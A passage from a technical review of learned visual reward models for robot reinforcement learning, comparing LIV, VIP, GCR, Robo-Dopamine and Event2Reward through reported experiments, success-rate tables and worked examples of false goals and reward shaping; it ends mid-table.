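The second environment, MetaWorld, has a drawer, a faucet and two mugs on a table, with six instructions such as "close drawer". The planner used the *cross-entropy method*, which samples action sequences, then samples again near the best ones. It compared 200 sequences of 20 actions. A video-prediction network predicted the future images, so a prediction error could also make S high.

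Ma and colleagues also trained LIV further on recordings from each environment, using 250 demonstrations in the kitchen and 50,000 episodes of random movement in MetaWorld, all with written descriptions. The table shows success rates in percent. LOREL classifies whether the change from the first image to the current one fulfils an instruction.

| Source of the reward | Kitchen, correct instruction | Kitchen, random instruction | MetaWorld, one round of search | MetaWorld, three rounds |
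|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV, human video only | 1.3 | 1.0 | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| LIV, after training on robot data | 20.0 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| CLIP, no robot data | 0.0 | – | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| CLIP, after LIV training on robot data | 15.2 | – | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| LOREL, robot data only | 9.6 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| R3M, human video only | 8.8 | 12.1 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| R3M, after training on robot data | 16.1 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 50.8 |

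In the kitchen, LIV trained only on human video had about the same success rate with the correct instruction as with a random one, so the instruction had almost no influence on what the arm achieved. After training on robot data, success with the correct instruction rose to 20.0 percent and success with a random one fell to zero.

R3M had a higher success rate than LIV (8.8 percent against 1.3), but it did even better with random instructions. Its training gives higher scores to frames that are further apart in time, and such frames usually look more different. R3M therefore rewards almost any large visible change, which in a kitchen often means opening something. Sometimes that change happens to be the requested task, so a success rate can also overstate how well a reward measures the task.

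The table has no results with random instructions for MetaWorld, so LIV's 29.7 percent is harder to interpret. Random actions often move objects there, so a planner may complete some tasks by accident. CLIP and R3M reached about 18 percent without robot data, and LIV's advantage over them better indicates what it learned from human video than the 29.7 percent does.

With more search, LIV improved slightly, CLIP lost 3.5 points and R3M lost 0.2. Ma and colleagues take the two declines as a sign that the stronger search exploited the CLIP and R3M rewards. But the declines are too small to show whether it did. CLIP's one-round result had a reported spread of 4.4 points, larger than its decline.

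An embedding can also do well in a planning test even if its intermediate distances would mislead a robot that learns step by step. Additional training with only the contrastive loss, which matches last frames with descriptions, raised CLIP from 0 to 3.2 percent in the kitchen and from 18.2 to 30.7 percent in MetaWorld. Yet the same kind of training had made LIV's curves uneven in the middle of a task. Ma and colleagues attribute CLIP's improvement to the planner scoring only the last image.

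### Stacking the wrong cube

In a 2026 experiment, Luo and colleagues used LIV's score as the only reward to train a policy by trial and error. The policy controlled a simulated arm that had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a blue cube lay nearby. The reward was the cosine similarity between the last frame and the instruction. Apart from LIV's scale factor, the undiscounted plain differences over an attempt add up to this reward minus a starting value that the policy cannot change.

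The policy could not invent new movements. It was a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into a sequence of actions, and Luo and colleagues kept this network fixed. Training only changed how often the arm used each of 24 noise patterns. They made four training runs with two learning algorithms and tested each policy from 64 starting situations, with these total outcomes:

| Policy | Red cube stacked | Blue cube stacked | Mean LIV similarity |
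|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81 of 256 | 72 of 256 | −0.170 |
| Trained on LIV | 16 of 256 | 177 of 256 | −0.163 |
| Trained on true task completion | 226 of 256 | 17 of 256 | −0.177 |

Training on LIV raised the LIV score and reduced success in all four runs. When the reward was true completion instead, the arm learned the task and the LIV score fell. The learning algorithms could therefore find the behavior needed for success, but training on LIV led them away from it because LIV gave the wrong outcome a higher score.

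This is the worst form of false goal, because real success is further from the goal in the embedding than failure is. The returns calculated for such a case imply that giving the robot more time or raising γ cannot help. A person can easily describe the mistake, which is that the robot stacked a blue cube instead of a red one. A cosine difference of about 0.014 between the two trained groups was enough to make the policy prefer the wrong stack.

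### Fixed recordings from a real robot

On a real arm, Ma and colleagues trained a policy to imitate recorded actions, with the weights exp(τR) described earlier. The method is called *reward-weighted regression*, and its loss is

loss = −E[exp(τR) · log π(a | image)]

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a. If every weight is 1, the method becomes *behavior cloning*, which imitates all recorded steps equally.

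There were four tasks: closing a drawer, pushing a bottle to a line, putting a toy watermelon on a plate and folding a towel. Three of them had 20 demonstrations each. For the drawer, Ma and colleagues combined 10 demonstrations with 20 failed attempts to make learning harder. Each recording had 50 steps and lasted two seconds. The success rates in percent come from 10 attempts per task and method:

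| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain imitation | No pre-training, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Push bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Place melon | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns use the same image features and the same recordings, so the weights account for the difference. The weights help in every task, and the weighted policy succeeds in 34 of 40 attempts overall, compared with 13 of 40 for plain imitation. The results for individual tasks are less certain. If the two methods were equally good at pushing the bottle, a gap as large as 9 successes against 5 would still occur about one time in seven.

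The benefit was greatest in the two tasks that depend on a decisive step, such as grasping the edge of the towel. When the weighted VIP policy failed with the melon, it still got the melon between its fingers, while the other policies often pushed the melon against the edge of the plate. The VIP policy sometimes tried again after failing to close the drawer or pick up the towel.

Pre-training on human video was essential. When Ma and colleagues trained a VIP network from scratch on the recordings of each task, every policy failed, and the safety system stopped almost all of the robot's movements.

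These results provide little evidence about exploitation, however, because the policy could learn only from actions that a person had recorded. If the embedding gave a very high value to an empty gripper above the plate, a robot that practises could discover this state and go there repeatedly. With fixed recordings, the error matters only if some recording contains a step towards that state, and most successful demonstrations do not.

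Even an error in the recorded data has a limited effect, because the policy cannot collect more reward by making the recorded step more extreme. It also cannot gain reward by circling or lingering, since the method never sums rewards over time.

The drawer is the most demanding test because two thirds of its recordings are failures and Ma and colleagues used τ = 1. At that setting, a rise of 2 in S multiplies the weight by 7.4, compared with 1.22 at τ = 0.1. If VIP had scored the failed attempts highly, the weights would have trained the robot to repeat them. Instead, the weighted policy closed the drawer in all 10 attempts. This shows that VIP's reward was informative about one set of failures, but people chose those failures, which makes them a weaker test than the ones a learning robot would find for itself.

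### A robot that practises with VIP's reward

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which a real robot arm practised with VIP's reward. Mrinal Verghese and Christopher Atkeson compared this reward with their own, which is also based on first-person human video but does not estimate distance to the goal.

The network predicts how points on an object, such as a microwave door, will move in the next frame. A program then tracks those points while the robot works and compares their direction of movement with the prediction. The reward for each step ranges from 0 to 1, and movement against the predicted direction earns 0. If the robot pulls at the air beside the handle, the door does not move and the reward is 0, even if the arm moves much as it would in a successful attempt.

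On the real robot, every policy began with imitation of 10 demonstrations. Verghese and Atkeson then froze this base policy and used reinforcement learning to train a second network that added corrections to its actions. Each run had 100 practice episodes, which took an hour to an hour and a half. There were three runs per reward and task, and the success rates come from 20 attempts with each final policy:

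| Task | Base policy | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23.3% ± 32.1 | 76.7% ± 20.8 |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8.3% ± 14.4 | 73.3% ± 7.6 |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 21.7% ± 10.4 | 56.7% ± 12.6 |

On average, practice with VIP's reward left the robot worse than before in all three tasks, but results varied widely between runs. For the microwave, the reported mean and spread fit final success rates of 0, 10 and 60 percent, so one of the three runs improved on the base policy. For the cloth, they fit rates of 0, 0 and 25 percent.

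Reporting the final policy's results matters here because VIP's success rate sometimes rose and then dropped just as fast during practice on the microwave. A cumulative maximum like the one in the 2022 experiments would have hidden these drops.

VIP did better in simulation than on the real robot. Verghese and Atkeson used two FrankaKitchen tasks, eight seeds and 300,000 steps of practice, and plotted the best policy so far. For the cabinet, VIP, motion prediction and a hand-made dense reward performed about equally well. For the microwave, motion prediction stayed close to the hand-made reward, while VIP learned more slowly but still faster than RoboReward, a large model that gives one rating at the end of an attempt. The real robot had only about 15,000 steps of practice, and VIP may have struggled there partly because it needs more to recover from misleading rewards.

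The comparison is somewhat uneven because VIP is a general network that accepts any goal image, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion network for each task. They describe VIP's reward as a distance between the current and goal states, so it is unclear whether they used the distance itself or the plain difference in distance between steps. A robot that can stay where it is has the same best policy under both rewards, so the choice affects how fast it learns more than whether it settles at a false goal.

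In one run, the robot settled on such a false goal. The goal image for the cloth showed the gripper above two corners lying on top of each other. The robot stopped picking up the first corner and instead moved straight to the opposite corner and stayed there, with the gripper in the right place but the cloth still flat.

Verghese and Atkeson examined an attempt at the microwave task in which the gripper missed the handle but pulled back anyway. VIP's reward stayed positive for part of the movement, and the value function the robot had learned from it did not reflect the failure. They believe such errors caused the unstable learning, though they plotted the rewards for only one failed attempt.

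In early tests of the motion-prediction reward, finishing the task ended the episode and stopped the positive rewards, so the robot kept handling the object instead of finishing. This reward also resembles the progress-only bonus that made the bicycle ride in circles, because it does not penalize movement in the wrong direction. For example, with γ = 0.99, a robot that swung a door back and forth forever and received rewards of 1 and 0 in turn would get a return of about 50, while opening the door in 10 steps and stopping would give at most 9.6.

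Verghese and Atkeson solved the problem by subtracting 1 from every reward. Endless swinging then has a return of about −50, and opening the door directly has a return close to 0. The network and its predictions stayed the same, so this case of lingering came from how the rewards added up, not from an error in what the network had learned from video.

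## Online robot learning and false goals

When VIP's distance is the only reward, a practising robot can settle on a false goal. Biza and colleagues added a success reward to VIP's distance in four simulated tasks, but the robot still learned only one of them. Their remedy, Goal-Contrastive Rewards (GCR), keeps the same form of reward but also trains the network on the robot's own failures.

The simulated robot is a Franka arm. In both Pick cube and Lift, it picks up a cube, but the camera angle and surroundings differ. In Can it moves a can, and in Stack it puts one cube on another. An attempt always lasts the full 100 steps in Pick cube, 400 in Lift and Can, and 800 in Stack, which takes between 20 seconds and almost three minutes at about five commands per second. The policy receives images from a shoulder camera and a wrist camera, but the reward network receives only those from the shoulder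 camera.

The reward for each step is

10 · [success + Φ(next) − Φ(current)]

where success is 1 if the task is done and 0 otherwise, and Φ is the similarity between the current image and the goal. The robot seems to collect the success reward at every step for as long as the task stays done, since average returns on Lift exceed 300. Finishing therefore doesn't cut off any later reward, which removes one common reason for lingering. Biza and colleagues acknowledge that the difference leaves out γ, and they call the resulting extra term, (1 − γ)Φ(next), a "slight bias".

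Their VIP differs slightly from the network released in 2022. It starts from CLIP, trains on EPIC-KITCHENS with LIV's method, and then trains on videos of the task with the VIP loss. It also uses LIV's cosine similarity instead of straight-line distance.

### The right pose without the cube

Biza and colleagues illustrate the same false goal as the cube example, an arm in the goal pose without the cube. A network trained on successful videos is likely to give this state a high value. In every such video the arm and the cube rise together, so the network can order the frames correctly using the arm's position alone. The VIP loss does little to make it use the cube's position as well.

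A robot learning by trial and error soon produces images in which the arm rises without the cube, because raising the arm alone is easier than lifting the cube. Biza and colleagues observe that learning robots tend to discover such gaps for this reason.

More training on the robot's own images did not solve the problem. The VIP loss uses the order of frames, which a failed attempt also has, and nothing in the loss marks that attempt's last frame as a failure.

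### Failed attempts as negative examples

GCR uses the success signal to supply this information. If an attempt ends without any success reward, GCR takes images from the last few frames as negative examples. These images are the most likely to resemble the goal, because a robot learning to maximize Φ will usually end up where Φ is high. A hyperparameter setting of 0.95 probably means that the images come from the last 5 percent of the attempt, which would be five frames in Pick cube and 40 in Stack.

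The full loss is

loss = VIP loss − ω₁ · S(goal, another goal) + ω₂ · S(goal, negative example)

where S is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and both weights are 1. The first added term pulls together goal images from different successful videos. The second pushes negative examples away from the goal. Suppose two goal images have a similarity of 0.9, and an image of the empty gripper in the goal pose has a similarity of 0.8 to the goal. The added terms come to −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1. If training changes the similarities to 0.95 and 0.2, they come to −0.75, so the loss falls. The network can achieve this only by using something that distinguishes the images, and with the arm in the same pose that has to be the cube.

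This contrastive part applies only to images from the ends of attempts. Biza and colleagues rely on the VIP loss to extend the correction to earlier frames. On VIP's distance scale, a frame's distance from the goal must be at least 1 plus 0.98 times the next frame's distance. If the empty-handed pose moves from distance 2 to 20, the frame before it should be at 20.6 or more, and the one before that at about 21.2 or more. The robot then loses reward both on the way to the false goal and on reaching it.

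However, the correction should not apply to the early frames. Successful and failed attempts share these frames, in which the gripper approaches the cube, and the robot still needs a reward for approaching. If negatives are taken only from the end, only the VIP loss applies to the early frames, and it also trains on successful videos.

The program repeats this throughout training. Each time the robot reaches a state with too high a value and fails, it supplies images that are used to lower that value. The buffer for negative examples holds 20,000 steps, enough for 200 full attempts at Pick cube but only 25 at Stack. Older mistakes eventually drop out of the buffer, so the network could forget them and the robot could return to an earlier false goal.

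GCR also depends on correct success labels. If the classifier misses a success, the program pushes images of the finished task away from the goal. If it labels a failure as a success, the robot gets the success reward at a false goal and the network gets no negative example. *Robometer* (2026) reports false successes of this kind from another learned reward model, RoboReward, which often gave its top score when the robot was handling the wrong object.

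### Results in simulation

Biza and colleagues ran each method with four random seeds. With GCR, the robot learned Pick cube, Lift and Can in all four runs, and Stack in one. With the VIP loss alone, it learned only Lift, whether they froze the network after training it on the task or kept updating it while the robot practised. With the success reward alone, the robot also generally learned only Lift.

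Biza and colleagues also compared GCR with four methods of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations. *Rank2Reward* (2024) learns from video which of two frames comes later, while GAIL, VICE and AIRL train a network to distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own behavior. All of these methods generally succeeded only on Lift, even though the reported Rank2Reward result was the best from four different image networks.

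The gap between Pick cube and Lift is informative because the robot does much the same thing in both. The cube looks smaller in Pick cube, and Biza and colleagues suspect that the baselines ignored it and fitted the arm's movements instead, which matches the false goal they illustrate. However, they did not test this explanation by changing only the cube's size, and the two tasks also differ in episode length and in how freely the gripper can rotate.

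A version with InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss that compares one matching pair with several non-matching ones, performed about as well as the version with the simple contrastive loss above.

### Difference or absolute value

Biza and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot with the value itself. They state the coefficients for this variant twice, inconsistently, but the formula that makes sense gives a reward of Φ(next) at each step without subtracting Φ(current). This absolute reward did about as well as the plain difference on Pick cube and Lift, but much worse on Can and Stack.

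When there is also a success reward, the two forms give different weight to looking close to the goal. The plain difference adds a weighted average of the future values of Φ to the return, and the absolute reward adds that average divided by 1 − γ. The robot's γ is 0.96, so the absolute reward gives Φ 25 times as much weight relative to the success reward, and a false goal needs a much smaller advantage in Φ to outweigh success.

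That would explain the results on Can and Stack, but other explanations are possible. The absolute reward is high at every step near the goal, even when nothing improves, so a learning algorithm has to pick out small differences between large returns. The comparable results on the easier tasks suggest that a robot can still learn with this extra reward when the potential is good enough.

Dashora and colleagues chose the absolute value instead of the difference for ViVa, a method that also adds a value learned from video to a success reward. They knew that a potential-based difference would preserve the best policy, but found that it made returns vary more, which could destabilize training. Small errors in the estimates of Φ may be the cause. If Φ truly rises by 0.02 per step but each estimate is off by about 0.05, the error in a difference is about 0.07 when the errors are independent, and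 the reward often has the wrong sign.

The two studies used different networks, tasks and learning algorithms, so they don't show which form is better in general. Both trained their networks on video from the robot's own environment, though ViVa's earlier training on Ego4D helped considerably when there was little of that video.

### Adding demonstrations

In a second set of experiments, Biza and colleagues gave the robot demonstrations with recorded actions and used RLPD, which mixes demonstrations into the experience the robot learns from. GCR's reward network received the same demonstrations as video. The table gives the mean return and its standard deviation over four seeds. The highest possible return is roughly the length of the attempt.

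| Task (steps) | Demonstrations | Success reward only | With GCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick cube (100) | 1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 28.3 ± 7.3 |
| Pick cube (100) | 5 | 54.6 ± 6.2 | 53.4 ± 2.1 |
| Lift (400) | 1 | 28.2 ± 42.0 | 306.8 ± 11.1 |
| Lift (400) | 5 | 271.7 ± 16.1 | 287.1 ± 21.7 |
| Can (400) | 20 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 89.3 ± 28.9 |
| Can (400) | 100 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 91.2 ± 22.9 |
| Square (400) | 110 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 22.6 ± 27.0 |
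| Stack (800) | 20 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 107.6 ± 21.7 |
| Stack (800) | 100 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100.1 ± 28.9 |
| Coffee (800) | 100 | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 8.4 |

With five demonstrations, the robot hardly needed the learned reward to learn to pick up a cube. On the longer tasks, 100 demonstrations did not help without the learned reward. With both the demonstrations and the reward, the robot learned Can and Stack in all four runs and Square in two. It occasionally completed Coffee but did not learn it reliably within 500,000 steps, or about 28 hours of simulated practice.

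The Stack results also help explain the earlier failures. GCR led to success in one run of four without recorded actions and in all four with them. Demonstrations give the robot examples of behavior that earns reward, but they don't change the reward for that behavior. The reward was therefore good enough for a robot to learn stacking, and in the three runs that failed, the robot probably found such behavior too rarely or not at all.

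### One to two hours on real robots

Biza and colleagues then ran GCR on two physical robots. A Franka arm learned to pick up a plush toy and to open a kettle by pressing its button, and a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, learned to open a drawer. The robots learned each task in one to two hours with GCR and learned none of them with the success reward alone.

A separate classifier supplied the success reward in each task. For the drawer task, a program outlined the drawer in images from a side camera and reported success if the outline had grown enough. For the toy task, it checked how high the toy's outline was. For the kettle task, it prompted GPT-4o to say whether the kettle was open and to answer no when unsure. That instruction could turn a successful attempt into a negative example, but only if GPT-4o missed the open kettle in every frame.

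Without recorded actions, the Spot found four different ways to open the drawer in separate runs. With RLPD, it always pulled the handle, as in the demonstrations. A reward based on images leaves the robot free to choose a method. This is useful if the demonstrated method isn't the best, but risky if the robot needs to follow it closely.

Learning also sped up when Biza and colleagues supplemented five recordings of the Spot with 100 videos of three people opening the drawer. In the simulated Lift task, 108 recordings of a different arm, a Kuka, also helped the Franka, but the benefit disappeared without the term that pulls goal images together. Without that term, training may do little to make the network treat a cube in one robot's gripper like a cube in another's.

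The physical trials compare GCR with the success reward alone. They show that the combined system is practical, but VIP with a success reward might also have worked on these three tasks. The evidence that negative examples improve performance comes from simulation.

### A potential that changes during practice

GCR's potential changes while the robot learns. If the stored rewards mix old and new versions of the network, the potentials no longer cancel, and a correction can itself create a loop that seems to earn reward.

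Suppose the arm moves from a state with Φ = 0.2 to the empty-handed pose, where Φ = 0.8. Ignoring discounting, the reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The network is then trained on the failure, which lowers Φ for the pose to 0.1. On a later attempt, the arm moves from the pose back to the first state, and the reward is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the robot's stored experience contains the old reward for entering the pose and the new reward for leaving it, the rewards for the loop add up to 0.7. Recomputing both with the new network gives −0.1 and 0.1, which add up to zero.

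GCR would not have the 1999 guarantee even with a fixed potential, because its difference leaves out γ. The changes make the potential more accurate, however. When the goal is false, this may be more useful than the guarantee, since a fixed potential would keep sending the robot to the same wrong place until the robot's value estimates had corrected for it.

### Why the success reward did not rescue VIP

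VIP's failures on Pick cube, Can and Stack have three plausible explanations. The missing γ may have made pursuing a false goal the best policy. The reward may have led the robot away from the real goal before it saw a success. Or the robot may have needed more time.

The missing γ cannot fully explain VIP's failure, because GCR succeeded with the same plain difference without γ, the same success reward and the same learning algorithm. The missing γ could still harm VIP alone if VIP's potential is poor, so the size of the effect matters.

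Pick cube allows a rough estimate of whether a false goal could outscore success. With five demonstrations, the average return was about 55 out of 100, so a trained arm had lifted the cube by about step 46. From then on, the success rewards have a discounted total of about 3.6. If Φ is the cosine itself, it ranges from −1 to 1, so a false goal can gain at most 2 over success from the plain difference. Lifting the cube would then be the best policy however wrong Φ was, and VIP's failure would have to be a failure to learn that policy. If Φ is instead divided by 1 − γ, as in LIV, its range is 50 times as large and this argument no longer works.

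The results across tasks are also evidence against discounting as the cause of VIP's failure on Pick cube. On Lift, the best average return implies success at about step 94, by which time discounting has reduced the total success reward to about 0.6. Discounting alone should therefore make Lift harder for VIP than Pick cube, yet VIP learned Lift. Biza and colleagues' explanation that the network failed to detect a small cube fits these results better.

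Exploration can be misdirected even when the best policy has no flaw. Luo and colleagues derive a rule for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Under this rule, a type of outcome becomes more frequent if it scores higher on average than the outcomes it can replace. Most attempts by an untrained arm end far from the goal pose, so raising an empty gripper scores above average and becomes more common, even if lifting the cube would score higher. An arm that learns from scratch soon moves far from its starting policy, so the rule can describe only the first stage of its training.

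Luo and colleagues tested the rule on two other reward models and a corrected version of one of them. They scored attempts by the initial policy and predicted whether training would make the robot act on the wrong object more often. Their predictions were right in all nine studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

The success reward alone also failed on the three tasks, so VIP's reward may have led the robot to a false goal, or it may have been too weak to help in the time available. *SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing the learned score with true success. When success is low, a high score indicates reward hacking and a low score means that the reward gave too little guidance. Biza and colleagues report how well the robot did the task in VIP's failed runs, but not how high Φ rose. Their illustration shows that the false goal existed, but not how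 many runs ended there.

Running VIP with the discounted difference, and nothing else changed, would show how much the missing γ matters. Giving VIP the recorded demonstrations would help distinguish a reward whose best policy is bad from a search that had not reached the goal. The published comparisons include neither experiment, so they establish only that a better potential solved the problem within the available practice time.

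### Other robots that practised with VIP and LIV

VIP can be part of a successful system. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors*, used it as the potential in a discounted difference and added a success reward of 100. A Franka arm practised five tasks, most of them for an hour, and then succeeded in 86 percent of test attempts:

| Task | Practice attempts | Starting program | After practice |
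|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 40 | 30% | 100% |
| Open door | 75 | 10% | 90% |
| Water plants | 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Unscrew bottle cap | 50 | 20% | 90% |
| Play golf | 115 | 20% | 70% |

GPT-4V wrote the starting program from an image and a description of the task. While learning, the robot kept its actions close to the program's and imitated its own successful attempts. The program is important because it helps the robot succeed early and makes a misleading potential less likely to draw it away from the task's goal.

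In simulation, Ye and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. Without the success reward, performance dropped sharply or the robot failed altogether, as the theory predicts for a discounted difference on its own. Without VIP, the robot still learned but needed more practice, especially to pick an object out of a bin. The success reward therefore determined what the robot learned, and VIP sped up the learning. Ye and colleagues did not test a version with the plain difference, so we can't tell from these experiments whether matching the discount helped.

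Liu and colleagues gave VIP a more favorable test than most, since they trained it on videos from the same simulator. They combined every learned reward with a success reward, weighted at ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 attempts. After 200,000 steps per task, VIP had done worse than TimeRewarder on all ten tasks. Replacing VIP's image network changed its results on individual tasks but not this ranking.

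Without the success reward, no method completed a single task within 200,000 steps, although the robots learned parts of the tasks. The success reward was therefore necessary in this experiment, but the learned reward also mattered, since TimeRewarder got better results. We cannot tell from the learning curves whether VIP's robots settled at false goals or just learned slowly.

LIV's clearest failure, stacking the blue cube instead of the red one, was also the easiest to repair. Luo and colleagues trained a verifier, a network that estimates whether an attempt succeeded, on attempts labelled by the simulator. They multiplied LIV's score by the verifier's output and trained the policy on the product. The policy stacked the red cube in 224 of 256 test attempts and the blue one in 15, almost the same result as training on true task completion.

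The average LIV similarity fell to −0.176 as the robot learned the task. LIV still scored the wrong stack higher than the correct one, but the verifier gave that wrong stack little reward. GCR corrects the potential itself, whereas the verifier corrects only the reward computed from LIV. Both need labelled failures, which human video lacks.

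## Adding a success signal and matching the discount

Newer systems than Ye and colleagues' provide more evidence on the form of the reward. They replace the embedding distance with a *progress model*, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and estimates what share of the task is complete. Two of these models, Robo-Dopamine and Event2Reward, train partly on human video.

### From a distance to a percentage

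Tan and colleagues trained Robo-Dopamine's progress model on about 3,400 hours of recordings. Roughly a quarter of the raw samples show people, and the rest show real or simulated robots. Annotators marked where one subtask ends and the next begins, whereas VIP's training has no such markers. Each subtask counts for the same share of total progress, however long it takes. In a task with four subtasks, a two-second insertion and a ten-second carry across the table are each worth 25 percent.

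The model compares a "before" view with an "after" view and outputs the change as a percentage. It measures progress relative to what was left to do, and setbacks relative to what the robot had already done. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 complete is +50 percent, because the robot has done half of the remaining 0.4, and falling from 0.6 to 0.3 is −50 percent. An estimate built from these changes stays between 0 and 1.

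Errors can still build up over a long attempt, so the program also uses the model to compare the current view with the start image and with the goal image. The potential Φ is the average of the three estimates.

### Why Robo-Dopamine rejects the plain difference

Tan and colleagues conclude that the plain difference encourages a robot to reach a high-progress state and stagnate there, because its discounted sum is a weighted average of future progress. As with VIP, this holds only if finishing is risky, needs a long detour or doesn't raise the progress estimate.

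This risk can arise in precise assembly. Suppose progress is at 0.9, and one final push either completes the task or knocks the part away, leaving progress at 0.2 permanently. Under the plain difference alone, pushing is better than waiting only if it succeeds more than 87.5 percent of the time. Adding a success reward of 1 lowers the threshold to about 39 percent. With the discounted difference and the same success reward, pushing is better than waiting forever if it has any chance of success.

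Robo-Dopamine uses this last combination:

reward = success + γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

On eight real-world tasks, such as fitting a block onto pegs and capping a pen, policies trained with this reward succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for a method that used only a success reward. In simulation, the final rates were almost equal, at 81.0 and 79.9 percent, but policies trained with the learned reward needed fewer attempts to reach their final rate.

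Tan and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed on three of the real tasks. Without the "policy-invariant" reward, average success fell from 85.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stalled there, which is the lingering failure the theory predicts.

It is unclear how much of this drop comes from the discount, because the paper does not define the replacement reward. If that reward was the plain difference alone, the experiment removed the success reward as well as γ. If it kept the success reward, the two versions differed by only (1 − γ)Φ(next) per step, which is at most 0.02 with the experiments' γ of 0.98. In that case, stalling would be the best policy only before quite risky steps. The paper also does not report the spread between runs for this comparison.

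The two rewards may also differ in how easily a robot gets out of a stall during training. Waiting at 0.9 gives a reward of −0.018 per step under the discounted difference and zero under the plain one. But the discounted difference also penalizes slow progress. Improving from 0.90 to 0.91 gives 0.98 × 0.91 − 0.90, or about −0.008. On a long task, many correct steps near the end would therefore get a negative reward.

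The paper also doesn't say whether the program sets the last potential to zero. Its proof assumes an attempt that never ends, in which the leftover potential vanishes. In a real attempt that succeeds at step 50 with Φ = 0.96, the leftover is worth 0.35 and the success reward 0.37, so leaving it in nearly doubles the incentive to finish. An arm that hovers at Φ = 0.9 until a time limit at step 100 gets only 0.12 from the leftover. Failing to zero the last potential is therefore fairly harmless as long as Φ is higher at success than anywhere else.

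### One model for progress and success

On real robots, Robo-Dopamine gives the success reward when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. This lets the robot practise without someone watching for success, but it changes what the theorem guarantees. Shaping still preserves the best policy for the success reward the robot receives, but that reward now depends on the model's estimate reaching 0.95, not on a separate check that the task is done.

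If the model assigns a progress of 0.96 to an empty gripper in the goal pose, the robot collects both the shaping reward and the success reward there. The false goal may be worth more than the real one because it is easier to reach. With γ = 0.98, a success reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.83 if received at step 10 and 0.37 if received at step 50.

Tan and colleagues recognize that a robot will reach states outside the training data, where the model may report high progress by mistake. They offer an optional consistency check, which compares the estimate from the start image, F, with the estimate from the goal image, B. In unfamiliar states the two tend to disagree. The program divides the disagreement by the average of the two estimates and turns the result into a weight:

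w = exp(−α · (|B − F| / average)²)

The program accepts the new estimate when the weight is near 1 and keeps the previous one when it is near 0. The simulations use α = 20. Suppose progress was 0.6 and the robot enters a strange state where F = 0.9 and B = 0.5. The weight is about 0.001, so progress stays at about 0.6 and the robot gains almost nothing from the unreliable estimate. The check can also hide a real setback if a part falls into an unusual position and the two estimates disagree about it.

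The check's main weakness is that a false goal can satisfy both comparisons. An empty gripper in the goal pose looks far from the start image and close to the goal image, so F and B may both be 0.95. The check is also least strict near the end of a task, around the success threshold, because it divides the disagreement by average progress. A disagreement of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.007 when average progress is 0.2, but 0.80 when it is 0.95. Tan and colleagues don't include the check in their ablation, so its practical benefit is unknown.

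A second camera may help more. The wrist cameras can show that the fingers are empty even when the arm hides the object from the front camera. In one test, the model labeled 180 recorded attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk as successes, partial successes or failures. It was right 92.8 percent of the time with several cameras and 83.9 percent with one. GPT-5, a general model from 2025, also scored 83.9 percent. Tan and colleagues note that general models often mistook near misses for successes.

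The 92.8 percent was measured with a different rule from the one that gives the success reward in training, so it does not measure how reliable that reward is. The test counted an attempt as a success if its final progress was above 0.8 and its average progress over the last third was above 0.6. The training rule requires only that progress reach 0.95 once. If each of 300 steps had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false reading that high, 26 percent of failed attempts would receive a success reward. Requiring high progress for several steps in a row would reduce these errors, but the robot could still get the reward by staying in a state wrongly scored as the goal.

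### A correct form with a poor potential

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by taking the success signal from the simulator or a person. It also uses the discounted difference in potential and sets the final potential to zero. It therefore shows more clearly what a poor potential does when the reward has the right form.

Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations, using the fraction of time elapsed as the label. A frame halfway through gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. This teaches a model that progress always rises, so it may keep raising its estimate after a robot has dropped the object. Failed attempts would be useful training data, but it is hard to decide whether to label a cup back on the table as 12 or 20 percent progress.

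It is much easier to say that progress is lower after the drop than before it. Nie and colleagues therefore collected about 73,000 real-robot attempts, most of them failures, and annotated when progress stalled, fell or recovered. If the model estimates progress at 0.60 before a drop and 0.55 after the robot picks the cup up again, the loss penalizes any estimate above 0.45 in between. An estimate of 0.50 adds a penalty of 0.05². During a stall, the loss allows the estimate to vary by only 0.02. Time labels from successful attempts set the overall scale.

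The network also receives five recent frames instead of one, as Liu and colleagues had suggested for ambiguous images. It trained on about 20,000 hours of successful recordings, more than three quarters of them human video, before training on the annotated attempts.

Nie and colleagues compared Event2Reward with Robo-Dopamine and Robometer, which combines time labels with success prediction and preferences between whole attempts. They tested ten tasks from each of four groups in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. All the learned rewards used the same shaping formula, with the discount matched and the last potential set to zero both on success and at the time limit. Setting it to zero at the time limit is consistent with the learning algorithm, which counted no reward beyond that point. In every case, reinforcement learning trained a network to correct the actions of the same frozen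 policy.

The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five seeds. Each run had 200,000 practice steps, or 1.2 million for the longer tasks in LIBERO-10.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
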